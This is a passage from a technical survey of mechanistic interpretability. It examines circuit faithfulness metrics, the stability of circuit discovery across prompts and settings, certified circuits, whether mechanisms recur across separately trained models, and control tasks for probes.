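where $m$ is the logit difference for the circuit $C$, the full model $N$, or the model with everything ablated, $\varnothing$. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0. This baseline changes the numbers too. If the full model's difference is 4, the circuit's is 3 and the fully ablated model's is −4, then $f$ is 7/8, or 88 per cent, where the older formula gives 75. Mueller and colleagues chose the logit difference on the strength of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, but they add that no choice of metric is perfect.

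They also measure $f$ for circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's edges, rather than choosing one size, and plot it as a curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that do it better than the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, so any departure from the full model increases it, and 0 is best.

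A set of circuits can't score well on both CPR and CMD if its CPR is far above 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one method in a competition on MIB had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 for IOI on GPT-2. If the area under a curve is 2.43, the area between the curve and the line at 1 must be at least 1.43, so the two scores have to come from different sets of circuits.

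MIB also shows that circuits score better when the search uses the same kind of ablation as the test. Mueller and colleagues ran a fast discovery method, edge attribution patching, with different ablations and tested all the resulting circuits by resampling from matched corrupt prompts. For IOI on GPT-2, the CMD was 0.03 when the search also used matched corrupt prompts, 0.29 when it used means and 0.30 when it used a simplified form of optimal ablation. Random circuits scored 0.75. They expected this because the search with matched prompts resembles the test, so the result doesn't show that matched prompts are the best choice in general.

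Vaidyanathan and colleagues criticise the way MIB combines results across circuit sizes. On a linear scale, circuits with up to 1 per cent of the edges account for only 1 per cent of the area, while circuits with more than half of the edges account for 50 per cent, although nearly any method does well at that size. They propose a score that averages on a logarithmic scale and gives no credit for faithfulness above 1. For one task on Qwen3-1.7B, they compare a method that works from the smallest circuits onwards with one that recovers nothing until the circuit includes about 1 per cent of the edges, and then overshoots. CPR and CMD both rank the second method higher, but the new score ranks the first higher, by 0.76 to 0.59.

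Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure how much corrupting the circuit itself damages the target task, and subtract the average damage to other tasks. On four of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads found by one established method hurt the target task about as much as removing those found by the best methods. On three of the five, it hurt the other tasks even more. A faithfulness score would not have shown this. The scores were designed alongside the group's own discovery method, which trains on corrupting the circuit and does well on that measure. A rival method that trains on corrupting everything else has better worst-case faithfulness, so here too, methods do best on the test that resembles their training.

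### Practice in 2026

Researchers still test faithfulness in different ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) resamples edges and compares full next-token distributions. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses means from 500 examples, leaves the most important token positions untouched, and counts how often the right objects are among the top predictions. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) combines a variant of CPR with zero ablation.

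The baseline can also make a score hard to interpret. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a circuit of MLP neurons by mean-ablating the other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards and leaving all attention heads intact. But a score of zero corresponds to a model with every head and every MLP neuron ablated. An empty circuit would still keep the attention heads and the MLP neurons before layer 16, so it could score well above zero.

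Faithfulness scores in newer models also depend on the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for the Python documentation task found by resampling from corrupt prompts. When tested with mean ablation instead, the circuits for Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00, while one for Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well under other ablations generally kept most of the model's edges. Testing a smaller circuit means replacing more of the model, so the choice of replacement probably matters most for the compact circuits that researchers most want to find.

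Some software now reports several scores instead of one. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that tests a circuit under resample, zero and mean ablation and lists each result separately. It also compares the circuit with random ones of the same size. A circuit that does well on all of these tests is more convincing than one with a single high score, and where the results differ, a reader can see which ablation the claim depends on.

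## Does circuit discovery return the same circuit on new prompts and settings?

### Scoring the edges and making the cut

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, but most newer circuits come from a program that scores every edge on every prompt, averages each edge's scores, and keeps the edges with the largest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that this makes circuit discovery a statistical estimation problem. The researcher wants each edge's average importance over all possible prompts for the task but has only a sample of those prompts. A different sample would give different averages and perhaps a different circuit.

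The exact score comes from patching. Let $m(x)$ be the model's result on a clean prompt $x$, such as the logit difference, and let $a_e(x)$ be the activation that edge $e$ carries. The program replaces it with the activation from a corrupt prompt $x'$ and measures the change:

$$S_e = m\big(x \mid a_e \leftarrow a_e(x')\big) - m(x)$$

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in the usual graph, and each needs its own run of the model on each prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced, avoids this by using the gradient, the rate at which the result changes as the activation changes:

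$$\hat{S}_e = \big(a_e(x') - a_e(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial a_e}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this score for every edge at once. The program then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

EAP can give the wrong score when the result doesn't change linearly with an activation. Suppose the result rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat after that. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one. Patching lowers the result by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. At activations of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the gradients are 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3. Multiplying that by the change in activation, −3, gives the correct score of −1.

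The cut-off can turn a small change in scores into a different circuit. If three edges score 0.50, 0.31 and 0.30 and the program keeps the top two, it keeps the first and second. If a new sample changes the last two scores to 0.30 and 0.31, it keeps the first and third. No score has moved by more than 0.01, but the two circuits share only one of the three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.33.

### One hundred bootstrap datasets

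Méloux and colleagues measured how much edge scores vary from prompt to prompt. They computed exact scores only for GPT-2 small because of the compute required. An edge's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates the exact scores, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise. When the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean, enough to reorder many edges near the cut-off.

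They then ran the whole discovery process repeatedly on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb to fit the noun) and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They varied the data by drawing 100 bootstrap datasets, generating new datasets for the same task, and paraphrasing the prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

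| Change to the data | Mean circuit error | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index under the bootstrap is above 0.8. The bootstrap average is far below that threshold, and even the paraphrase figure, 0.799 before rounding, is slightly below it.

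The order of the rows is odd because a newly generated dataset should add at least as much sampling noise as a bootstrap dataset of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes, but this doesn't explain why new datasets did so much better than bootstrap ones.

The averages also cover different tasks, since the paraphrasing experiment left out subject-verb agreement. On the five model-task combinations common to all three experiments, the mean Jaccard indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the missing task makes the gap look smaller than it is.

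For IOI on Llama 3.2 1B, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on 66 per cent of prompts, and the circuits from new datasets disagreed on 15 per cent. Resampling alone is unlikely to explain this gap. On the instruction-tuned model, the bootstrap error for IOI was 69 per cent, the same as in most runs of a separate experiment that didn't resample the data. The bootstrap experiment probably started from a different, harder dataset, or kept a different number of edges. The table is therefore poor evidence that circuits are more robust to new wording than to resampling.

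Several of the Llama circuits were also poor explanations. The circuits for subject-verb agreement had a bootstrap Jaccard index of 0.66 on the base model but disagreed with that model on 80 per cent of prompts. IOI on GPT-2 small is a fairer test, with an error of 0.11 and a bootstrap Jaccard index of 0.67.

### What small circuits do to the measure

Many of these circuits are tiny. On IOI, the circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the settings. If two circuits have six edges each and share five, their union has seven edges and their Jaccard index is 5/7, or 0.71. Two six-edge circuits therefore score above 0.8 only if they are identical, while two 100-edge circuits that share 99 edges score 0.98.

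Small circuits can also look perfectly stable. GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement had a Jaccard index of 1.00 in both experiments that included the task, but under nearly every setting the circuit was a single edge.

Large circuits overlap by chance, so *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares discovered circuits with random ones of the same size. The discovered circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for the random ones (lower is better). Discovery therefore did better than chance, though the study covers only one model and one task.

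### Same error, different edges

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the settings. The table shows the results for Greater-Than on the instruction-tuned Llama. The last column compares each of the seven circuits with their median circuit, which here is the one in the top row.

| Scoring method | How scores are combined | Replacement value | Edges | Circuit error | Jaccard index with median circuit |
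|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupt prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 |
| Gradient at both ends only | Sum | Corrupt prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.419 |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupt prompt | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean at each position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupt prompt | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 |
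| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupt prompt | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 |

"Inputs" means that EAP-IG takes its steps between the two prompts' input vectors, and "activations" that it takes them between activations inside the model.

The index of 0.086 slightly exaggerates the difference, because a circuit with 10 edges can't score above 10/28, or 0.36, against one with 28. But the two share only three edges, so 7 of the 10 edges in the smaller circuit are missing from the larger one. Changing the replacement value arguably changes what is being measured, as it does for faithfulness scores. But that can't explain the differences among the five rows that replace activations with those from the corrupt prompt, because those rows differ only in how the program estimates or combines the scores.

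Six of the seven circuits have an error of about 0.20, so very different circuits may explain the model equally well or equally badly. All five circuits in the corrupt-prompt rows have the same error to two decimal places, and the same divergence from the model's output probabilities to two significant figures. When a circuit keeps only 10 or 20 edges and the program overwrites everything else, the choice of edges may hardly affect the output. Measuring the error of an empty circuit would show whether this is the case.

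### How much of it is noise?

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) tested whether circuit instability in vision transformers shrinks with more data, as it should if small samples are the only cause. The study drew 20 circuits for each image class, using between 8 and 128 images per circuit. The mean Jaccard index rose steadily with the number of images.

Better scoring helps too. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, noticed that EAP-IG gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, although an activation may hardly move in some steps and jump in others. Their method, CEAP, weights the gradient at each step by how far the activation moves:

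$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial m(x^k)}{\partial a_e}\,\big(a_e^{k+1} - a_e^{k}\big)$$

One study compared the circuits that CEAP and EAP-IG found on four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, for four models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped across the prompt sets at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful.

Whole components are also easier to recover than edges. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on components in several model families and got Jaccard indices of 0.80 to 0.92 across three seeds. On IOI, however, another discovery method in their toolkit found an equally faithful circuit that contained none of the heads in the published one, a disagreement that more data wouldn't remove.

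Some of the variation seems to come from the model itself. When Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit on each prompt separately, the subject-verb prompts for GPT-2 small fell into two groups of sentence templates. Circuits overlapped heavily within a group and almost not at all between groups. If the model handles two kinds of sentence differently, a circuit averaged over both depends on how much of each the dataset contains.

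*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether differences between circuits found on different prompts exceed sampling noise. For one pair of prompt variants in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on the target variant was 93 per cent faithful on that variant, while the circuit found on the other variant was only 39 per cent faithful on it. The target variant's circuit also did worse on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, and both gaps were larger than the bootstrap variation.

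### When several circuits fit

Non-identifiability differs from noise in that even unlimited data couldn't single out one circuit, because several pass the test equally well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard say that their results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Stable results wouldn't rule it out either. With enough prompts, a rule that keeps the top 20 edges will return the same 20 every time, even if another 20 would pass the test equally well.

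Looking for rival explanations directly requires a network small enough to check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. They tested every circuit in one of these networks by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that gave the right answer on every input.

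They then counted the ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "true", but AND if the threshold is 0.7. The activations support both readings equally, and the interpretation of later neurons must fit whichever is chosen. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings, or about 45,500 in all.

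Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. For each, they searched for neurons whose activations, when swapped between inputs, had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

Some of the 85 circuits share a mechanism, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. The test was also lenient, since it covered only the final answers to a task with four possible inputs. But even choosing the smallest circuit left more than one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates, perhaps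 because a network that performs more tasks has fewer unused components.

Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. An exhaustive search is impossible in a language model. They accept that the problem of multiple circuits might disappear in large language models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

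*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that circuits found on different prompts can differ in their edges but still work in much the same way. It reports 75 circuits found in five Pythia models with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes those that have little effect when patched. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and the tokens ranged from common to rare. Circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, but so did circuits from repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency. Edges found only for one frequency band also improved performance on the others. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared across most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuit's performance.

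The tests could detect a real difference. In small transformers trained to follow either of two rules depending on a cue, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components in six of the models, and the circuits in those models also differed in function. For the copying task, ACDC seems to have returned different selections from one redundant mechanism. This is less troubling than the XOR result, where the competing explanations describe different algorithms.

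### The IOI circuit on harder prompts

The best-known circuit has held up better than these results might suggest. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested it on prompts where its supposed algorithm, discarding repeated names, should fail (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*). They added "Mary was happy" to the usual prompt about John and Mary, so that both names occur twice and the algorithm leaves no answer. GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" above "John" about 89 per cent of the time.

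The original circuit even outperformed the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. With a third "Mary" in the prompt, the circuit's logit difference was 3.17 and the model's was 1.23. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The original circuit lets the duplicate token heads receive input only from the second "John", so the ablation overwrites their input from every other position. The heads therefore can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, and the circuit always suppresses "John", an advantage the full model doesn't have.

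They then repeated the original path-by-path search on the new prompts, and it returned the same 26 heads. The circuit for two Marys needed 10 edges beyond the original 110, and the circuit for three needed 20, which gives overlaps of 92 and 85 per cent. With these edges, the circuits recovered 77 and 78 per cent of the model's logit difference.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 reuses the heads. The high edge overlap is less surprising, because the researchers built the new circuits by adding to the old one and decided which effects were large enough to count. They also didn't repeat the search on fresh samples. The result is compatible with automatic methods returning unstable edge lists, since a model can keep using the same heads while the less important connections between them move in and out of the top $k$.

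### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues propose a remedy in *Certified Circuits* (2026). They wrap an existing discovery method in a voting procedure:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, and run discovery on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge or neuron makes it into the circuit.
3. Include a component if its inclusion probability is above a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.95, and exclude it if its exclusion probability is. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

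The procedure comes with a guarantee for any dataset that differs from the original by at most $r$ added, removed or replaced examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

A changed example can affect a run only if it is not deleted. With $r$ changed examples, at least one remains with probability $1 - p^r$, so a component's inclusion probability can fall by at most that much. If the inclusion probability starts above $\tau$ and $1 - p^r$ is at most $\tau - 0.5$, the inclusion probability stays above one half. With the settings for images, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the second condition holds for one changed example but not for two.

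Anani and colleagues prove only that a majority of runs will still agree, which is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit itself won't change. Suppose discovery always includes a certain neuron unless one odd image is present. If that image replaces another, the neuron's inclusion probability falls from 1 to 0.6. That is still a majority, but it is below the 0.95 threshold, so a second run of the procedure would abstain and drop the neuron.

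The guarantee also holds with only 99.9 per cent confidence, because it rests on a finite number of runs. It applies only to a fixed discovery method with fixed settings, so it doesn't cover a switch from EAP to EAP-IG. It doesn't show that the circuit is correct or unique.

For language, Anani and colleagues used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts per task. On IOI, the certified circuit matched the full model's 100 per cent accuracy with 13 per cent of the edges, compared with 30 per cent for plain EAP-IG. On Greater-Than, the figures were 1 and 4 per cent. The certified IOI circuit still has about 4,200 edges, far more than the circuits in the variance study have.

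The guarantee for Greater-Than covers 50 changed prompts out of 100, but it required a deletion probability of 0.99. A typical run then keeps about one prompt, and under the stated rule 37 per cent of runs would keep none. The software's handling of those empty runs could matter a great deal when an edge needs more than 90 per cent of the votes.

The certified circuits for ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, were 95 per cent accurate, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary circuits, and used about half as many components. But each circuit was tested only on images of the class it was built for, so a circuit biased towards that answer does well. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94 per cent and the full model 7 per cent. A circuit that succeeds where the model fails does not describe the model faithfully, as the IOI circuit's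 performance on repeated names showed.

Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 40 seeds on 100 image classes, and the circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.97. The seeds changed only which images each run deleted, so this mainly shows that 1,000 runs are enough for the vote to be stable. In a harder test, which repeated the search on different kinds of images, the certified circuits again generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, although both varied widely on images of objects outside the model's known categories.

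## Do separately trained models contain the same mechanisms?

Nearly all circuit tests so far kept one trained model fixed and changed the prompts, the ablation or the settings. To find out whether GPT-2 small's way of solving the IOI task is typical, a researcher would have to train the same architecture from a new seed and examine how the second model solves the task.

The second model might use the same algorithm, discarding the repeated name and copying the other. It might also use the same components in the same places, so that head 9 of layer 9 copies the name in both models. Or the two models might have the same representation up to a rotation, with concepts arranged in the same pattern but turned to a different angle. For example, one model could place "Monday" at (1, 0) and "Tuesday" at (0, 1), and the other could place them at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The days are 1.41 apart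 in both models, although none of the coordinates match. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

### One algorithm, many versions

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks small enough to reverse-engineer completely. They trained them to combine the elements of mathematical groups, and the simplest case is adding hours on a clock. The network turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

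$$2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of hours and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. With $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 and 5 become 270 and 150 degrees. Their sum is 420, which is the same angle as 60, or 2 o'clock. With $k = 5$, each hour is 150 degrees, so 9 and 5 become 270 and 30 degrees. Their sum is 300, which is the angle for 2 at this frequency. Both frequencies work, and a network can also use several at once. A correct description of a network with $k = 1$ would give the wrong angles for eight of the twelve hours in a separately trained network with $k = 5$, even though both use the same algorithm.

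For other groups, matrices replace the frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks consistently learned this algorithm, but which matrices they used, how many, and the order in which they learned them varied with the seed. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Even weak universality can fail. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that models with different starting weights can learn qualitatively different circuits for this kind of clock arithmetic.

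*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced the circuits for four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, across 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name mover heads appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens regardless of model size. Later in training, some heads weakened or stopped performing their function and others took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. It was also similar across model sizes. The Pythia circuits differed from the original IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Copy suppression heads, which make the model less likely to repeat a word it already predicts, lower performance in GPT-2's circuit but raise it in Pythia's.

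These results are encouraging, but Tigges and colleagues identified heads by testing for roles already described in other models, and such tests are better at finding familiar roles than new ones. They also had only one training run of each size, so they could not compare seeds.

### When heads form, and where

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit. He proposes five axes along which circuits can correspond:

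- **Functional:** they do the same job.
- **Developmental:** they form at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they sit in similar layers.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The other axes help specify which parts of a finding should carry over to another model.

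He tested the developmental and positional axes on a very simple component, the 1-back head, which attends to the token just before the current one. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and gave all 36 models sentences from English stories. If $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ sends from token $i$ to the previous token, its score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

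$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

The timing was very consistent across models. Strong 1-back heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 per cent of the variance in their highest scores over training. In larger models the heads formed slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached higher scores. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for models of the same size trained with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

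The heads' positions were less consistent. In Pythia 14M, they formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. The positional results also changed when Trott measured 1-back attention differently, but the developmental results did not.

The agreement in timing may be less impressive than it looks, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will have a high correlation. Most of Trott's 16 checkpoints also come from the first 1,000 steps, so he could have missed later differences in timing. He measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model's predictions depend on them, so the experiment doesn't test the functional axis.

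More specialised heads also seem to occur in different layers in different training runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) compared nine seeds of Pythia 14M, studying heads that help the model distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. According to a position paper, *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), the layers of the most important heads varied from seed to seed.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues compared all the attention heads in a model instead of one kind. They trained small GPT-style models of 26 designs, using 50 seeds for each design with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each with 12 layers. On 100 prompts, they recorded how much each token attended to every other in each head, then computed the cosine similarity of these attention patterns between pairs of heads. A head's stability is its similarity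 to its best match in the same layer of another run, averaged over runs.

In one eight-layer design, the average stability of attention heads fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing heads to match those in any layer raised the scores only slightly. At the scale tested, training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that handles the penalty on large weights separately, made heads more stable in deeper models with almost no change in how well the models predicted text.

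The scores are harder to interpret because unrelated heads can have similar attention patterns. In a GPT-style model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends entirely to itself in every head. On a two-token prompt, the cosine between two heads' patterns is therefore 0.5 even if the second token attends only to the first token in one head and only to itself in the other. More generally, if every token attends to just one token and the two heads match only for the first token, the cosine is $1/n$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens. This may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found lower stability on longer prompts.

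They also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble other heads in the same layer, while those in the middle layers are more distinct. A head that resembles others in its layer is easier to match in another run, so the lower scores in the middle layers may partly reflect how varied those heads are. Comparing each score with the score for a randomly chosen head in the same layer would help show how much of the difference comes from this variety.

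### How many neurons recur?

Models can also share individual neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran 100 million tokens through five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other models whose activations correlated most with its own. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the other model's neurons within each layer. They subtracted the baseline's best correlation from the original one, averaged the difference across the other models, and called a neuron universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5.

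Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, 4.16 per cent of those in GPT-2 small and 1.26 per cent of those in Pythia 160M were universal. Most of these universal neurons had a clear interpretation. For example, some responded to a particular letter and others to medical text.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed this up at three points in training and found that the share of universal neurons rose from 4.7 to 5.7 per cent. That share depends heavily on the threshold, and at the last checkpoint it was 11.3 per cent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 per cent with 0.6. Their five GPT-2 small models came from the same public collection that Gurnee and colleagues used, so this is a second analysis of the same training runs.

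Nandan and colleagues report that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that removing about 94 per cent of GPT-2 small's MLP neurons barely affects its predictions. That is hard to believe, and the experiment is worth repeating with equal numbers of neurons in each group.

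The low percentages don't show that models share few concepts, because two models could learn the same concept and spread it over different neurons.

### Shared feature spaces

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing SAE features. They paired features from different models by how strongly their activations correlated on the same text. They dropped pairs whose features responded mainly to things like punctuation or had no top word in common, and kept only one-to-one pairs. This usually left 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs.

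Two measures were then used to compare how the models arrange the remaining features. SVCCA finds directions in the two spaces along which the features line up, and allows the spaces to be stretched as well as rotated. RSA measures whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. Stretching changes these distances, so RSA is closer to a test of whether the spaces are the same up to a rotation.

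For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when Lan and colleagues paired the features at random. The RSA score was only 0.195, but still far above the random score of 0.0004. The two models' features are clearly related, but the evidence that one feature space is a rotated copy of the other is much weaker. Neither score covers the features that the filters removed.

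Some of the mismatch comes from the SAEs, because their features vary with the seed even on a single model. When Lan and colleagues used their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens, only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs passed the filters. With ready-made SAEs, some trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20 to 30 per cent passed.

Bali and colleagues found more agreement in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, than in the attention heads. But they compared residual streams using a measure that ignores rotations, and they compared heads using cosine similarity, so the two sets of scores aren't on the same scale.

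Lim and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gröger and others, which found that much of the apparent convergence between models disappeared after they calibrated broad measures of similarity, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours persisted. Coarse comparisons may hide real differences. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares two-dimensional maps of four seeds of a small model and finds a strikingly similar overall layout, with some unexplained differences.

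### Why researchers rarely test large models

To compare seeds, researchers need several complete training runs, and most large models have only one public run. Training another is expensive. On the same data, one run of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model takes about 29 times as much computation as one run of the 410-million-parameter model. Researchers therefore depend on collections that someone else has trained:

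| Collection | Runs | Model size | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | BERT-base | Yes |
| GPT-2 replications | 10 | 124 and 355 million parameters | Yes |
| PolyPythias | 50 | 14 to 410 million parameters | Yes |
| Llama 2 replications | 10 | 7 billion parameters | No |

For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes and added them to the original Pythia runs. They stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. Each run has 154 checkpoints, so researchers can study when a mechanism forms as well as whether it does. A new seed changes both the starting weights and the way the training text is divided into batches, so researchers can't tell from these runs which of the two causes a difference.

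The runs also vary in behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how well the multiple-choice answers of different seeds agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5, which means that two models that spread their answers evenly over four options would give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the 410-million-parameter runs, where the training loss had spiked. A researcher with only one of those two runs could not have known that it was unusual.

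### When a sibling differs

If a mechanism doesn't recur in a second training run, the account of it may still be completely correct for the first model, though it is false for the second. Suppose an auditor correctly identifies the heads that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and the developer then trains the model again from a new seed. The new model may refuse just as often, but a monitor that tracks the same heads could be measuring components that now do something else.

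How much of her work the auditor can reuse depends on what the models share. If they share an algorithm, she knows what to look for but must again find the attention heads that implement it. If they share a representation up to a rotation, she can translate a direction from one model to the other, provided she can work out the rotation. If they share neither, she has to start over.

Universality would save researchers a lot of work, and without it they can't assume that what they learn from GPT-2 small applies to the models people use. One could argue that an auditor doesn't need it, because she cares about the model she is auditing and automated tools can search each new one. Trott accepts that automation might reduce the need to generalise, but argues that researchers would still need a way to describe how models resemble each other.

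Fine-tuning changes a model less than retraining does because it starts from the existing weights. Lan and colleagues compared the first Gemma 2B with its instruction-tuned version at one layer. About half of the feature pairs passed their filters, and the SVCCA score was 0.84. Findings may therefore carry over to a fine-tuned model more often than to a retrained one, although the RSA score was only 0.25.

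## Does probe accuracy measure the representation or the probe?

A probe that labels parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy may be using grammatical information in the model's activations, or it may have learned the grammar during its own training. Suppose a model gave every word its own random vector. A flexible classifier with enough labelled examples could learn which vectors go with "noun" and which with "verb", and it would score well because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. More generally, a flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling of the inputs as long as the activations identify them.

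### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, using newspaper text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their control task works as follows:

1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word, keeping roughly the tag frequencies of the real data. "Cat" might get the tag for a past-tense verb.
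2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on these labels and test it on held-out sentences.

Most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences, so high accuracy is possible. But the probe can reach it only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

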